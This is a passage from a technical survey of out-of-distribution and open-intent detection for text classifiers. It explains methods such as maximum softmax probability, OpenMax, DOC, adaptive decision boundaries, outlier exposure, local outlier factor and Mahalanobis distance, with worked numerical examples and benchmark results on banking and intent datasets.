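Zhang and colleagues plotted the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of known, near and far queries in Banking. Near queries had higher values than far ones, and their values overlapped with those of known queries. Where the two groups overlap, raising the threshold to reject more near queries also rejects more known ones. Training RoBERTa on the full set of known-intent examples further raised its confidence on near queries, which it should have rejected.

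RoBERTa tended to mistake a withheld intent for one particular known intent, so the researchers tested whether shared words were responsible. For the most commonly confused pairs, they found the five words that the two intents most often shared, ignoring very common words such as "the". For bill_due and bill_balance, these were "bill", "pay", "need", "know" and "due". They then replaced these words in the validation queries with RoBERTa's placeholder for a missing word and ran the classifier again.

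Most of the pairs that had been confused were still confused. One query, originally about when to pay a water bill, kept little more than "what day" and "my water", yet RoBERTa still assigned it to bill_balance with 84% confidence. Another, about improving a credit score, lost both "credit" and "score", and RoBERTa assigned it to credit_limit_change with 86% confidence.

Shared keywords are therefore not the only cause of high confidence. But a query full of placeholders is unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may treat it differently from a complete sentence. The test also doesn't show which other clues led to the original errors.

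One possible cause, suggested by the newsgroup experiment, is that the classifier never had to learn to tell a withheld intent from a similar known one. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, trained a network to decide whether two queries have the same intent. All 15 banking intents were known in that study, and one training pair contrasted a question about when a bill is due with one about how much is owed. Withholding bill_due removes every such pair. A classifier can then sort all its training queries correctly by labelling anything about a bill's details as bill_balance.

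That earlier study used only CLINC150's out-of-scope queries as unseen inputs. With five examples per intent, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier rejected 93.3% of them in Banking, and the new method rejected 94.7%. Neither figure measures how the systems would handle an unsupported banking request.

### Choosing splits by similarity

Picking similar intents by hand works for a domain with 15 intents but is harder to repeat across many datasets. Some researchers use the way a dataset organises its labels. Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, which describes a tool for building text classifiers, define four distances:

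- **Close.** Held-out classes from the same broad category as a known class.
- **Mid.** Held-out classes from other categories in the same dataset.
- **Far.** Texts from a dataset in another domain.
- **Very far.** Strings of random letters.

The evaluation mixes unseen classes at the available distances from the known ones in equal shares, and reports one F1 score for out-of-distribution (OOD) texts. When the detection tool had no OOD examples to train on, this score was 76.1% on SNIPS, 43.3% on BANKING77 and 37.8% on HWU64, a set of requests to a home assistant. These scores don't measure how much performance falls as the unseen classes get closer to the known ones. The mixture also varies between datasets, because only those with grouped labels can supply a close set. The tool's rejection threshold may contribute to the low scores, because it is tuned with random-letter texts as the OOD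 examples. A threshold that separates bank queries from random letters can be much too lenient to reject queries from a withheld banking intent.

In research on images, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, label each class of images as ID or OOD according to how similar it is to the training data. Automating this choice makes a split easier to repeat, but they found that a detector's measured performance depends on which technique they use to judge similarity.

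*Text Meets Topology* uses a language model to assess how similar the classes are, based on their names and any available descriptions. The researchers tested seven datasets with a random split and with the similar and dissimilar splits that the model produced. One dataset, Cora, is a network of 2,708 computer science papers in seven categories, linked by citations. For each split of Cora, the researchers withheld three categories and trained a classifier that uses both the text and the links.

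MSP had an AUROC of 86.8% on one of the two splits chosen by the language model and 78.4% on the other. The paper's own detection method, TNT-OOD, reached 91.6% and 83.7%. AUROC therefore varied more with the choice of withheld categories (about eight points) than with the choice of method (about five).

It is less certain that similarity caused the eight-point gap. The paper labels the easier split "dissimilar" in its results table, as one would expect, but "similar" in its list of withheld categories. The two splits also leave different known categories, which the MSP classifier identified with 91.1% accuracy in the easier split and 87.8% in the harder one. Some of the gap may come from known categories that are harder to tell apart.

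A more basic problem with Citeseer, a citation network with six categories, is that the three categories withheld in one split are the three kept in the other. Both splits therefore separate the same pairs of categories, so if similarity is symmetric, the known and withheld classes are equally similar overall in both. MSP scored 79.9% on one split and 78.9% on the other. A simple check would be to compute the average similarity between known and withheld classes for each split and publish it with the results.

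### When a near class is part of a known one

An unseen class that is close enough to a known one may be better described as a subdivision of it. BANKING77 has separate intents called card_not_working, virtual_card_not_working and contactless_not_working. Zhang and colleagues' random draw withheld all three, but another draw could keep card_not_working as a known intent and withhold the other two. A customer whose contactless payments fail does have a card that isn't working properly, so someone who saw only the known intents would reasonably choose card_not_working. The benchmark would count that choice as a failure to reject. The same could happen with getting_virtual_card and get_disposable_virtual_card, since a disposable virtual card is a kind of virtual card.

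These intents were distinct when the annotators could choose between all of them. With two of the labels withheld, the name card_not_working also covers the contactless query, but the query probably falls outside the class as its training examples define it, because they contain few or no contactless faults. If there are only five examples, most kinds of card fault will be missing, including many that do belong to the class, so a detector that rejected every missing kind would reject many supported requests.

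Whether a contactless fault is an unseen class or a new subcategory of a known one depends on how broadly the developer intended `card_not_working` to apply. The toy cars in *kFolden* presented the same problem.

One way to decide whether a new request belongs to a known intent is to ask whether the assistant's response to that intent would also be right for the request. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) notes that intents in working systems range from very broad to very specific, depending on the actions they trigger and what the assistant is for. If the bank responds to card_not_working by passing the customer to an employee, accepting the contactless query does no harm. If it responds by posting a replacement card, accepting a query about a virtual card is a mistake. This test clearly separates bill_due from bill_balance, because the amount owed does not answer a question about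 the due date.

Other cases remain ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues withheld the intent exchange_rate but kept exchange_via_app, so "What rate will I get if I change euros in the app?" could reasonably belong to either. They checked by hand whether the far queries were related to the known domains. A similar check on the near queries, by people who saw only the known intents, would help separate detection errors from disagreements about where an intent ends.

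## Detection from the classifier's own outputs

Most attempts to recognise unseen classes begin with the numbers a trained classifier already produces for every text. The simplest example is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), but near queries often have a high MSP. Some researchers have kept the classifier and computed a different score from its outputs. Others have replaced the softmax function, drawn boundaries around the known classes, or trained the classifier on imitations of unseen texts.

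### Other scores from the same outputs

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_m / T))

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, which can change which of two texts has the higher MSP, but only with three or more classes. Suppose "How much can I send Ana?" gets logits of 2, 1.9 and −5 for balance, transfer and lost card, and a question about the weather gets 1, 0 and 0. At T = 1 their MSPs are 52% and 58%, so the weather question looks more like a supported request. At T = 10 they are 40% and 36%, so the supported request correctly scores higher. At high temperatures the score depends on how far the top logit lies above the average of all the logits. The first question is clearly not about a lost card, and its logit of −5 for that class lowers its average.

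The gains in practice are small. When Li and colleagues added temperature scaling to their detector, AUROC rose by 0.3 to 1.5 points on six of their test sets. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, tested ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with a slight change to the input. Even though they chose ODIN's settings on the test data, it reached only 75.6% on HuffPost news with five known classes, against 74.1% for MSP.

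The energy score, log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m)), keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Subtracting five from each of the student loan question's logits (1.6, 0.6 and 0.2) lowers its energy score from 2.08 to −2.92. A low score indicates that a text belongs to an unseen class. On CLINC150 with all 150 intents known, Kim and colleagues set each method's threshold to accept 95% of supported queries. At these thresholds, MSP accepted 20.1% of the out-of-scope queries and the energy score accepted 16.0%.

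Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

H(p) = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_m log p_m)

For the student loan question, with probabilities of 62%, 23% and 15%, the entropy is 0.92. The maximum for three classes is log 3, or 1.10, and the difference of 0.18 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal probabilities. Ranking texts by entropy or by this divergence therefore gives the same order. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the divergence and found its results closely tracked those of MSP.

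The variant that did so much better on ROSTD replaces equal probabilities with the class frequencies q in the training data:

D(p, q) = p_1 log(p_1 / q_1) + … + p_m log(p_m / q_m)

In the earlier example, where the class frequencies are 80%, 15% and 5%, the meaningless text has a divergence of 0. The oddly worded lost card report, with predicted probabilities of 30%, 10% and 60%, has a divergence of 1.16. Entropy ranks the two texts in the wrong order, since it is 0.61 for the meaningless text and 0.90 for the report.

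### Open-space risk and balls around class centres

A linear classifier accepts everything on one side of a boundary, however far it lies from any training text. Fei and Liu used a measure from image recognition, open-space risk, to describe the problem:

R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts a text as belonging to the class and 0 elsewhere. S is a large ball containing all the class's training texts, and O is the part of S far from their centre. The risk is the share of the accepted space that lies in O. In two dimensions, if the training texts lie within 1 unit of their centre and the classifier accepts everything within 3 units, 8/9 of the accepted area lies in O, a risk of 89%. Reducing the accepted radius to 1.5 units lowers the risk to 56%. In ten dimensions, the same radius would give a risk of 98%, because volume grows with the tenth power of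 the radius.

However, the measure is based on volume, and real texts are not spread evenly through the space. An unsupported banking question probably lies close to the supported ones, so a classifier can reject everything in a large empty region and still accept the question.

Fei and Liu's cbsSVM accepts a document into a class only if it is similar enough to the class's centre, which limits the accepted region to roughly a ball in the original feature space. To compute the centre, it takes 16 times each word's average weight in the class's own documents and subtracts 4 times its average weight in all others. If "statement" has an average weight of 0.5 in balance requests and 0.1 elsewhere, its weight in the centre is 7.6. "Account", with 0.5 in both, gets 6.0, so words that are common everywhere count for less. The system then describes each document by ten similarities to the centre,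 from five measures applied to both single words and word pairs. A support vector machine (SVM), which finds a boundary between two groups, uses those ten numbers to separate the class from the rest. If the classifiers for balance, transfer and lost card give a student loan question probabilities of 0.41, 0.12 and 0.08, the system rejects it because none reaches 0.5.

cbsSVM had the best macro-F1 of ten methods in 23 of 28 settings. With five of the 20 newsgroups known it scored 59.3%, and an ordinary linear SVM with the same threshold scored 55.2%, so the ball itself was worth about four points. The method works best if the documents of a class spread out equally in all directions from the centre. It also needs similar known classes to set a tight radius, as the experiment with the X Window System group showed.

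### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax for image classifiers in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015). It keeps an ordinary softmax classifier and adds a score for "unknown" afterwards. *MetaMax* (2022) and *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) both describe the procedure, which in slightly simplified form is:

1. Average the logit vectors of each class's training examples.
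2. Measure how far the correctly classified examples lie from their class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances.
3. For a new text, measure the distance d to the average of each of its top few classes, and compute F(d) = 1 − exp(−(d/λ)^κ), where λ and κ come from the fit.
4. Move the share F(d) of each of those logits to the unknown class, and apply softmax to all m + 1 values.

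Suppose a student loan question produces logits of 4, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into a 94% probability for balance. Its logits lie 5.9 units from the average for balance requests, and the fitted parameters are λ = 5 and κ = 2, so F(d) is 0.75. If OpenMax adjusts only the top class, the logit for balance drops from 4 to 1 and the logit for unknown is 3, which makes the probabilities 10% for balance and 76% for unknown. OpenMax can therefore reject a text that MSP would accept with confidence if the text's logits are unusual for the predicted class.

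Bendale and Boult found that using more distances in the fit made OpenMax better at rejecting unseen images, but that its performance on the validation images fell when they used more than 20. Shu and colleagues object that choosing such settings requires examples of unseen classes.

### DOC's separate yes-or-no decisions

DOC, Shu and colleagues' own method, drops softmax. Its last layer has one sigmoid function per class, p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−d_i)), where d_i is the class's logit. Each sigmoid learns to separate its class from all the other known classes. The probabilities need not add up to one, so all of them can be low. DOC rejects a text if every p_i is below its class's threshold t_i, and otherwise returns the class with the highest probability. The threshold is:

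t_i = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ_i)

To find σ_i, DOC mirrors the probabilities of the class's own training texts around 1, so that 0.94 gets a partner at 1.06, and takes the standard deviation of the combined set. If four balance requests received 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.90, σ is 0.062 and the threshold is 0.81. A student loan question with a balance probability of 0.7 would pass the usual threshold of 0.5 but fails this one. If four transfer requests received 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, σ is 0.27 and the formula gives 0.19, so the threshold stays at 0.5. DOC therefore raises the threshold above 0.5 only for classes whose training texts received probabilities close to 1.

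The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage, by the share of classes known.

| Method | Newsgroups, 25% | Newsgroups, 50% | Newsgroups, 75% | Newsgroups, 100% | Amazon reviews, 25% | Amazon reviews, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cbsSVM | 59.3 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 85.2 | 55.7 | 58.6 |
| OpenMax | 35.7 | 59.9 | 76.2 | 91.9 | 41.6 | 64.2 |
| DOC, all thresholds 0.5 | 75.9 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 92.6 | 51.1 | 66.2 |
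| DOC | 82.3 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 92.6 | 61.2 | 66.6 |

With 25% of the newsgroups known, DOC leads OpenMax by 47 points and cbsSVM by 23. With 75% known, it leads them by 10 and 14 points, and on the Amazon reviews it leads OpenMax by only 2.4. On the newsgroups, most of the gain over OpenMax comes from the sigmoids, since DOC scores 75.9% even with a fixed threshold of 0.5. The stricter thresholds raise the score by 6.4 points when most test posts belong to unseen classes and lower it by 1.2 when most belong to known ones.

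DOC and cbsSVM differ in both their classifiers and their rejection methods. DOC uses a neural network with pretrained word vectors, and it leads by 7.4 points even when every class is known and there is nothing to reject. Comparing DOC with OpenMax is cleaner because both use the same type of network, but Shu and colleagues ran OpenMax with its default settings.

### Learning a radius for each intent

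Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, applied the idea of a ball to intents. Their method, known as ADB, first fine-tunes a classifier on the known intents. It then computes the centre c_k of each intent's vectors and learns a radius Δ_k by minimising the average gap between the training queries and the boundary:

L = average of | ‖z_i − c_k‖ − Δ_k |

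Here z_i is the vector of a training query and k is its intent. Training queries outside the ball increase its radius, and those inside reduce it. *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022), a follow-up, explains that a larger ball identifies more known queries but is likely to let in more unseen ones. If five balance requests lie 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units from their centre, the gaps add up to 11 for a radius of 3 and to 15 for a radius of 5. The radius of 3 is therefore better, and the stray request at 10 barely affects this choice. With that radius, the method rejects a new query at 3.5 units if no other ball contains it.

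This loss is lowest when the boundary is at the median distance, which would leave about half of the training queries outside. But ADB must reject fewer than half of the test queries from known intents, because it could not otherwise reach its F1 of 86.4% on the known BANKING77 intents at the 75% ratio.

Zawbaa and colleagues compare these methods on three intent datasets with BERT as the shared network, following the TEXTOIR platform. The table gives the F1 on unseen queries, as a percentage, when 25% and 75% of intents are known. DA-ADB is the follow-up's version of ADB that also takes distances into account when training the vectors.

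| Method | CLINC150, 25% | CLINC150, 75% | StackOverflow, 25% | StackOverflow, 75% | BANKING77, 25% | BANKING77, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, threshold 0.5 | 59.3 | 63.9 | 11.7 | 37.9 | 39.4 | 46.1 |
| OpenMax | 77.5 | 75.2 | 34.5 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| DOC | 90.8 | 83.9 | 62.5 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 63.5 |
| ADB | 92.4 | 84.9 | 91.0 | 74.1 | 85.1 | 67.3 |
| DA-ADB | 93.2 | 86.0 | 92.7 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 69.4 |

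The methods rank in the same order in every column, and ADB's lead over DOC ranges from 1 point on CLINC150 to 28 on StackOverflow. At the 25% ratio, however, rejecting every query would score about 86% on StackOverflow and BANKING77, so most of the low scores come from systems that accept too many queries from unseen classes.

A method's score can also depend heavily on who implements it. Zhan and colleagues also ran DOC with BERT on BANKING77 with 25% of intents known, and got an F1 of 31.4% on unseen queries, compared with 76.6% in the table. This 45-point gap is larger than any gap between DOC and ADB.

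Recent work has changed the shape or number of the boundaries. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025) replaces balls with ellipsoids, which can be wider in some directions than others. Xu and colleagues (2026) split each intent into two clusters and give each cluster the radius μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its training queries' distances from its centre. They reject a query that falls outside every cluster's radius. If a cluster has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and λ = 0.5, its radius is 2.3, so a query 2.5 from the centre falls outside that cluster.

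On BANKING77 with 75% of intents known, this raises the F1 on unseen queries to 86.5%, compared with ADB's 67.3%. But the F1 on known intents falls from 86.4% to 70.3%, and the radius may contribute as much to that drop as the models that label accepted queries. If distances follow a bell curve, the λ = 0.5 used for CLINC150 leaves 31% of a cluster's training queries outside it, and the λ = 1 used for BANKING77 leaves 16%. Some of those queries may fall inside another cluster, but the rest are wrongly rejected.

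### Training with imitation outliers

All these methods learn only from known classes. The alternative is to also train the classifier on examples it should reject. Since real examples of the unseen classes aren't available, researchers create substitutes or take them from other datasets.

In outlier exposure, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich train the classifier on texts from an unrelated dataset alongside the known classes. An extra term in the loss pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities on the unrelated texts. With three known classes, this term is lowest when an unrelated text gets a probability of one third for each class, and higher when it gets, say, 62%, 23% and 15%. The method assumes that whatever separates the unrelated texts from the known classes will also distinguish users' later texts that belong to unseen classes. The usual objection is that no collection covers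 every kind of unseen text. Kim and colleagues also argue that a classifier learns to reject texts very different from the known classes too easily to gain much from them.

Zhan and colleagues combined borrowed sentences with outliers made by mixing the vectors of two queries from different known intents:

h = θ h_a + (1 − θ) h_b, with θ between 0 and 1

If a balance request has the vector (4, 0) and a transfer request has (0, 2), giving the first a weight of θ = 0.25 and the second 0.75 produces (1, 1.5), a point on the line between them. The classifier learns to put such points, along with sentences from reviews and a question-answering dataset, in an extra class, so it needs no threshold. The table shows the F1 on unseen CLINC150 queries as a percentage.

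| Outliers used in training | 25% of intents known | 75% of intents known |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed sentences only | 36.9 | 48.3 |
| Mixed vectors only | 87.8 | 80.4 |
| Both | 92.4 | 86.3 |

The borrowed sentences help little by themselves, which agrees with what Larson and colleagues found when they added Wikipedia sentences. Most of the improvement comes from the mixed vectors, presumably because they lie near the known intents. Using them assumes that unseen intents lie between known ones. That is plausible for a fee question in an assistant that handles payments and transfers, but an intent can also lie beyond all the known ones in some direction, where no mixture can fall. Some mixtures may also fall inside a known intent. The researchers suspect this is why accuracy on BANKING77 dropped significantly when they raised the number of mixed vectors per training batch from the usual 400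 to 5,000.

The results have not transferred well to other set-ups. Zhan and colleagues report an F1 of 74.9% on unseen StackOverflow queries at the 25% ratio, while Zawbaa and colleagues list 52.2% for the same method.

DETER, Zawbaa and colleagues' system, uses both kinds of outlier and rejects any query whose top probability is below 0.7. It reaches 97.9% on unseen queries in BANKING77 at the 25% ratio and 93.3% at 75%, far above every method in the earlier table. Three features of the experiment make it hard to attribute this lead to the outliers. The BANKING77 test set includes the added CLINC150 queries. Zawbaa and colleagues had tuned one of DETER's two text encoders on unlabelled CLINC150 text, and with an untuned encoder the 97.9% falls to 89.8%. They also report using unselected intents as out-of-scope examples during development, so the held-out classes may not have been wholly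 unseen.

Pseudo outlier exposure, a method from Kim and colleagues, makes outliers from texts in the known classes. It finds the words that receive the most attention from the network and replaces them one at a time with a placeholder, until the text lies further from the known classes than any training text does. In "Send £50 to Ana", it might replace "Send" first and then "£50". During training, random words replace the placeholders, and the classifier learns to distinguish these texts from the known classes.

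On HuffPost news, this raised the AUROC of MSP from 74.1% to 74.6%, and on CLINC150 from 95.7% to 96.6%. A distance-based score gained two points on the news and 0.1 on CLINC150. The imitation assumes that an unseen text resembles a known one without the words that indicate its class. But an unseen text can be a complete sentence with its own indicative words, such as a question about when a bill is due. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the words with the most attention may not determine the label.

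*kFolden* uses real texts as outliers by treating each known class as unseen in turn. For k classes it trains k sub-models. Sub-model i learns to classify the texts of the other k − 1 classes and to give equal probabilities to the texts of class i:

L = L_classification + γ · D(p, equal probabilities)

The first term covers the visible classes, and the second covers class i, weighted by γ. At test time the system averages the sub-models' outputs, counting each sub-model's missing class as 0%. For example, if there are three known classes and the text is a balance request, the sub-model without balance gives 0% for balance and 50% for each of the other two classes. The other two sub-models each give balance 96%, so the average for balance is 64%. If every sub-model is undecided on a text from an unseen class, each known class averages 33%.

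Averaging several models helps detection even if none of them has seen an outlier, so Li and colleagues also tested an ensemble of ordinary classifiers of the same size. On news with four known topics and unseen ones such as health and entertainment, one RoBERTa classifier had an AUROC of 82.5%, the ensemble 82.9% and kFolden 83.6%. On Reuters with seven known subjects, the scores were 67.4%, 69.3% and 69.7%, so most of the gain on Reuters came from averaging. kFolden relies on a new class differing from the known ones in much the way they differ from each other. Four broad news topics provide few examples of closely related classes to learn from. A dataset with many similar classes would provide more, but Kim and colleagues point out that the computation grows with every class, and CLINC150 would need 150 networks. The method also doesn't work with two classes, since each sub-model would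 have only one left to predict.

A large language model can generate out-of-scope requests to train a smaller classifier, as in a 2025 method by Chen and Wang that Xu and colleagues describe. These requests can be fluent and close to the known intents, but their variety is limited to what the large model produces.

### Novelty and difficulty

An ambiguous request for a known class and an unsupported request can both get a low MSP, but they need different responses. "Is there enough to send Ana £50?" could be a balance or a transfer request, so the assistant should ask which the user wants. If a user asks about student loans, which the assistant doesn't support, it should say it can't help.

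In Hendrycks and Gimpel's newsgroup experiment, MSP detected classification errors with an AUROC of 89% and posts from unseen groups with an AUROC of 75%. The classifier's average top probability was lower on the posts it misclassified (53%) than on posts from unseen groups (65%). On Reuters with 40 known subjects, the average was higher for errors (62%) than for stories on unseen subjects (47%), and MSP detected those stories better (95%) than the errors (91%).

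Shu and colleagues object that OpenMax treats texts with similar logits for several classes as probably unseen, when they may only be hard to classify. DOC has the same problem. Each of its sigmoids is trained to output low values for the other known classes, so for a request that is equally likely to be balance or transfer, the ideal output is 0.5 for both, and a threshold of 0.81 rejects the request. Training on mixed vectors can make this worse, because an ambiguous request is also likely to lie halfway between balance and transfer.

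A classifier can also make the opposite error and assign high confidence to an unseen text. RoBERTa, for example, still labelled the bill query bill_balance with 84% confidence after the query's keywords were removed. MSP, temperature scaling, entropy and the energy score all depend only on the logits, so if a question about a due date produces the same logits as one about the amount owed, each method gives both questions the same score and no threshold can separate them. Separating them requires changing the training or using information from elsewhere in the network.

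Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026) try to measure the sources of doubt separately. Their method, HolUE, represents a text by a direction and a concentration, which is low when the text is unclear. It derives two quantities from the divergence between the probabilities after reading the text and those assumed beforehand, which include a share for unknown classes. One quantity depends on how the text's probabilities are spread over the known classes, and the other grows with the concentration. A small network then combines the two to predict whether the system has made any mistake: accepting a text from an unseen class, rejecting one from a known class or choosing the wrong class.

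Each method is scored by removing the texts it rates most doubtful and measuring how much the F1 of the remaining decisions improves. A score of 0 is no better than removing texts at random, and a score of 1 matches a method that identifies every error. The table gives results for a system that wrongly accepts 10% of unseen texts.

| Measure of doubt | CLINC150 | Yahoo! Answers | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
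| Closeness to the rejection threshold | 0.15 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Clarity of the text alone | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| HolUE | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.36 |

Closeness to the threshold does worse than chance in two of the three columns, so a borderline score is a poor guide to which decisions are wrong. HolUE's advantage depends on the setting, though. On CLINC150, when the system accepts half of the unseen queries, HolUE scores 0.60 and closeness to the threshold scores 0.59. The combining network also learns from errors on validation data. For Yahoo! Answers, those data contain the same unseen topics as the test. The authorship test uses unknown authors who don't appear in the validation data, so its lower score of 0.36 is a better guide to performance on classes that nobody anticipated.

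## Detection from distance and likelihood

A classifier with three intents reduces the 768 numbers in a text's vector to three logits, so two texts can have the same logits even if their vectors are far apart. Distance methods measure how far a new text's vector is from the vectors of the training texts. Likelihood methods estimate how probable the text is under a language model.

### Local outlier factor

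The local outlier factor (LOF) is high for a text that lies in a sparser region than its nearest training texts do. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each text's vector is a single number. Three balance requests lie at 0, 1 and 2, three transfer requests lie at 20, 24 and 28, and a new text lies at 5. With k = 2 neighbours, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each training text B, find k-dist(B), the distance to its second-nearest neighbour. This is 2 for the request at 2, and 1 for the request at 1.
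2. Find the two training texts nearest to the new text A, here those at 2 and 1, and compute reach(A, B) = max(k-dist(B), d(A, B)) for each. The results are max(2, 3) = 3 and max(1, 4) = 4.
3. Average these distances and take the reciprocal as the new text's density. The average is 3.5, so the density is 0.286.
4. Compute the neighbours' densities in the same way (0.667 and 0.5), and divide their average by the new text's density. The LOF is 0.583 / 0.286, or 2.04.

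A LOF near 1 means a text's surroundings are about as dense as those of its neighbours. A new text at 31 is also 3 units from the nearest training text, but its LOF is only 1.09 because the transfer requests are far apart. A fixed distance limit would treat the two new texts alike.

LOF relies on unseen classes falling in places that are sparse compared with the nearest known class. A held-out class between two known ones may not meet this condition. A text at 11, midway between the balance and transfer requests, has a LOF of 3.75. But if another intent is spread loosely over 37, 41 and 45, a text at 32.5, halfway between that intent and the transfers, has a LOF of only 1.33, even though it is 4.5 units from the nearest known text.

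### Margin loss and the results on SNIPS and ATIS

LOF works better if each class is compact, so Lin and Xu trained their network with the large-margin cosine loss, a method from face recognition:

L = average of −log( exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / (exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s cos θ_j)) )

Here θ_j is the angle between the text's vector and the weight vector of class j, and y is the correct class. The scaling factor s is 30 and the margin m is 0.35. Suppose a balance request has a cosine of 0.7 with balance and 0.5 with transfer. Without the margin, balance gets a probability of 99.8% and the loss is 0.002, so training barely changes the vectors. The margin reduces the 0.7 to 0.35, which lowers the probability to 1.1% and raises the loss to 4.5. Training therefore keeps moving the request's vector towards balance and away from transfer.

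Lin and Xu used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions, and averaged the results of ten runs. The table gives the percentage F1 on unseen intents for each share of known intents.

| Intents known | MSP, threshold 0.5 | DOC | LOF, ordinary training | LOF, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, 25% | 0.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| SNIPS, 50% | 6.2 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| SNIPS, 75% | 8.3 | 63.9 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
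| ATIS, 25% | 8.1 | 61.6 | 67.3 | 69.6 |
| ATIS, 50% | 15.3 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| ATIS, 75% | 17.2 | 37.7 | 38.9 | 39.6 |

Margin loss adds 13 to 15 points on SNIPS at the two higher ratios but no more than 2.3 on ATIS. Lin and Xu point out that the SNIPS intents come from different domains, so ordinary training can separate them with a simple rule and leave each class loosely clustered. The ATIS intents all concern flights, and the unseen ones overlap in meaning with the known ones.

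They also blame this overlap for the steep fall on ATIS as more intents become known, but the mix of known and unseen queries in the test set probably contributes. The largest quarter of the ATIS classes supplies about 94% of the training texts, and larger classes are more likely to be selected as known. So few test queries are unseen at the 75% ratio, which lowers F1 even if the detector makes errors at the same rates.

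The lead of LOF with margin loss over MSP comes mostly from thresholds. When Gangal and colleagues tuned the settings of both methods on validation data that included the held-out SNIPS intents, MSP reached an F1 of 81.6% with 75% of intents known, and LOF with margin loss reached 76.2%.

*A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System* (Lin and Xu, 2020) combined LOF with a softmax score. The method chose a softmax temperature using only known intents, set a threshold for each intent much as DOC does, and converted both scores to probabilities before combining them. It gave the best ATIS results of the two studies (71.1%, 66.6% and 41.7%), but on SNIPS it reached only 73.0% and 71.0% at the two higher ratios, well below LOF with margin loss. The new runs of DOC and its softmax variant on ATIS also scored slightly higher than the old ones, so the margin method no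 longer led at 50% and 75%.

The follow-up added a collection of telephone conversations in which the classes are types of utterance. LOF did worse than DOC at every ratio, and its score fell from 21.1% to 4.5% as more classes became known. The classifier was only 77% accurate even when it knew every class, and Lin and Xu suspect that inconsistent labels kept it from learning useful vectors. LOF can't compensate for vectors that mix the known classes together.

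High accuracy on known classes doesn't guarantee good vectors for local outlier factor (LOF). In the comparison published with *DROID*, which uses BERT, with 25% of intents known, LOF had an F1 of 92.0% on unseen CLINC150 queries and 7.1% on unseen StackOverflow queries. Margin loss raised the StackOverflow score to 36.9%, far below the score from rejecting every query.

### Mahalanobis distance

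A simpler approach measures the distance to the centre of each known class. But a class may spread widely in one direction and hardly at all in another, so the same distance can be ordinary or extreme. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d(x) = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the text's vector, μ_c is the average vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each coordinate varies within the classes and which coordinates vary together. If vectors have two unrelated coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, a text 3 units from the centre along the first coordinate scores 9/9 = 1, while one 3 units away along the second scores 9/1 = 9.

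Podolskiy and colleagues replaced RoBERTa's MSP with this score, which raised AUROC from 97.1% to 98.4% on CLINC150, from 99.3% to 99.8% on ROSTD and from 95.3% to 97.6% on SNIPS. The improvement depends on the network, since the same change lowered a CNN's AUROC on SNIPS from 93.7% to 87.1%.

Podolskiy and colleagues explain RoBERTa's results by how fine-tuning arranges the known classes. On CLINC150, the class centres are at right angles to one another on average and have similar lengths, and queries cluster tightly around them. The known queries therefore vary mainly in about as many directions as there are classes. Out-of-scope queries stand out in the remaining directions, where known queries barely vary, so dividing by the variance gives those differences heavy weight. They did not find this pattern in the CNN or in RoBERTa without fine-tuning.

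A text of an unseen class would be easy to detect if the network placed it halfway between two of these centres, because it would lie about 14 units from each in Euclidean distance, while a typical known query lies less than 6 from its own. But the network may not place it there. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepts requests to read one. On SNIPS, scores drop sharply when searching for film screenings is known and searching for creative works is held out, because training on the other known intents does little to teach the network to tell the two apart.

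A variant of the score ignores the labels and uses a single centre for all known texts. In principle, it fails badly on an unseen class near that centre, because a text exactly at the centre gets a distance of zero, lower than any known text elsewhere. Yet on CLINC150 the variant did about as well as the original and needed less training data, which suggests that few of the out-of-scope queries lay near the centre.

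*DROID*'s comparison also includes a label-free method from *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021). It computes Mahalanobis distances at every layer and feeds them to a one-class SVM, which learns the region that ordinary texts occupy. With 75% of the BANKING77 intents known, its F1 on unseen queries was 33.4%, lower than the roughly 40% a system would get by rejecting every query in the usual test set.

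### When there are few examples

Estimating the covariance matrix takes far more data than estimating the class centres. Five examples for each of ROSTD's 12 intents give only 60 vectors of 768 numbers, which don't vary in most directions, so the matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, ignores directions with zero variance, although these may be the ones in which texts from unseen classes differ from the training texts.

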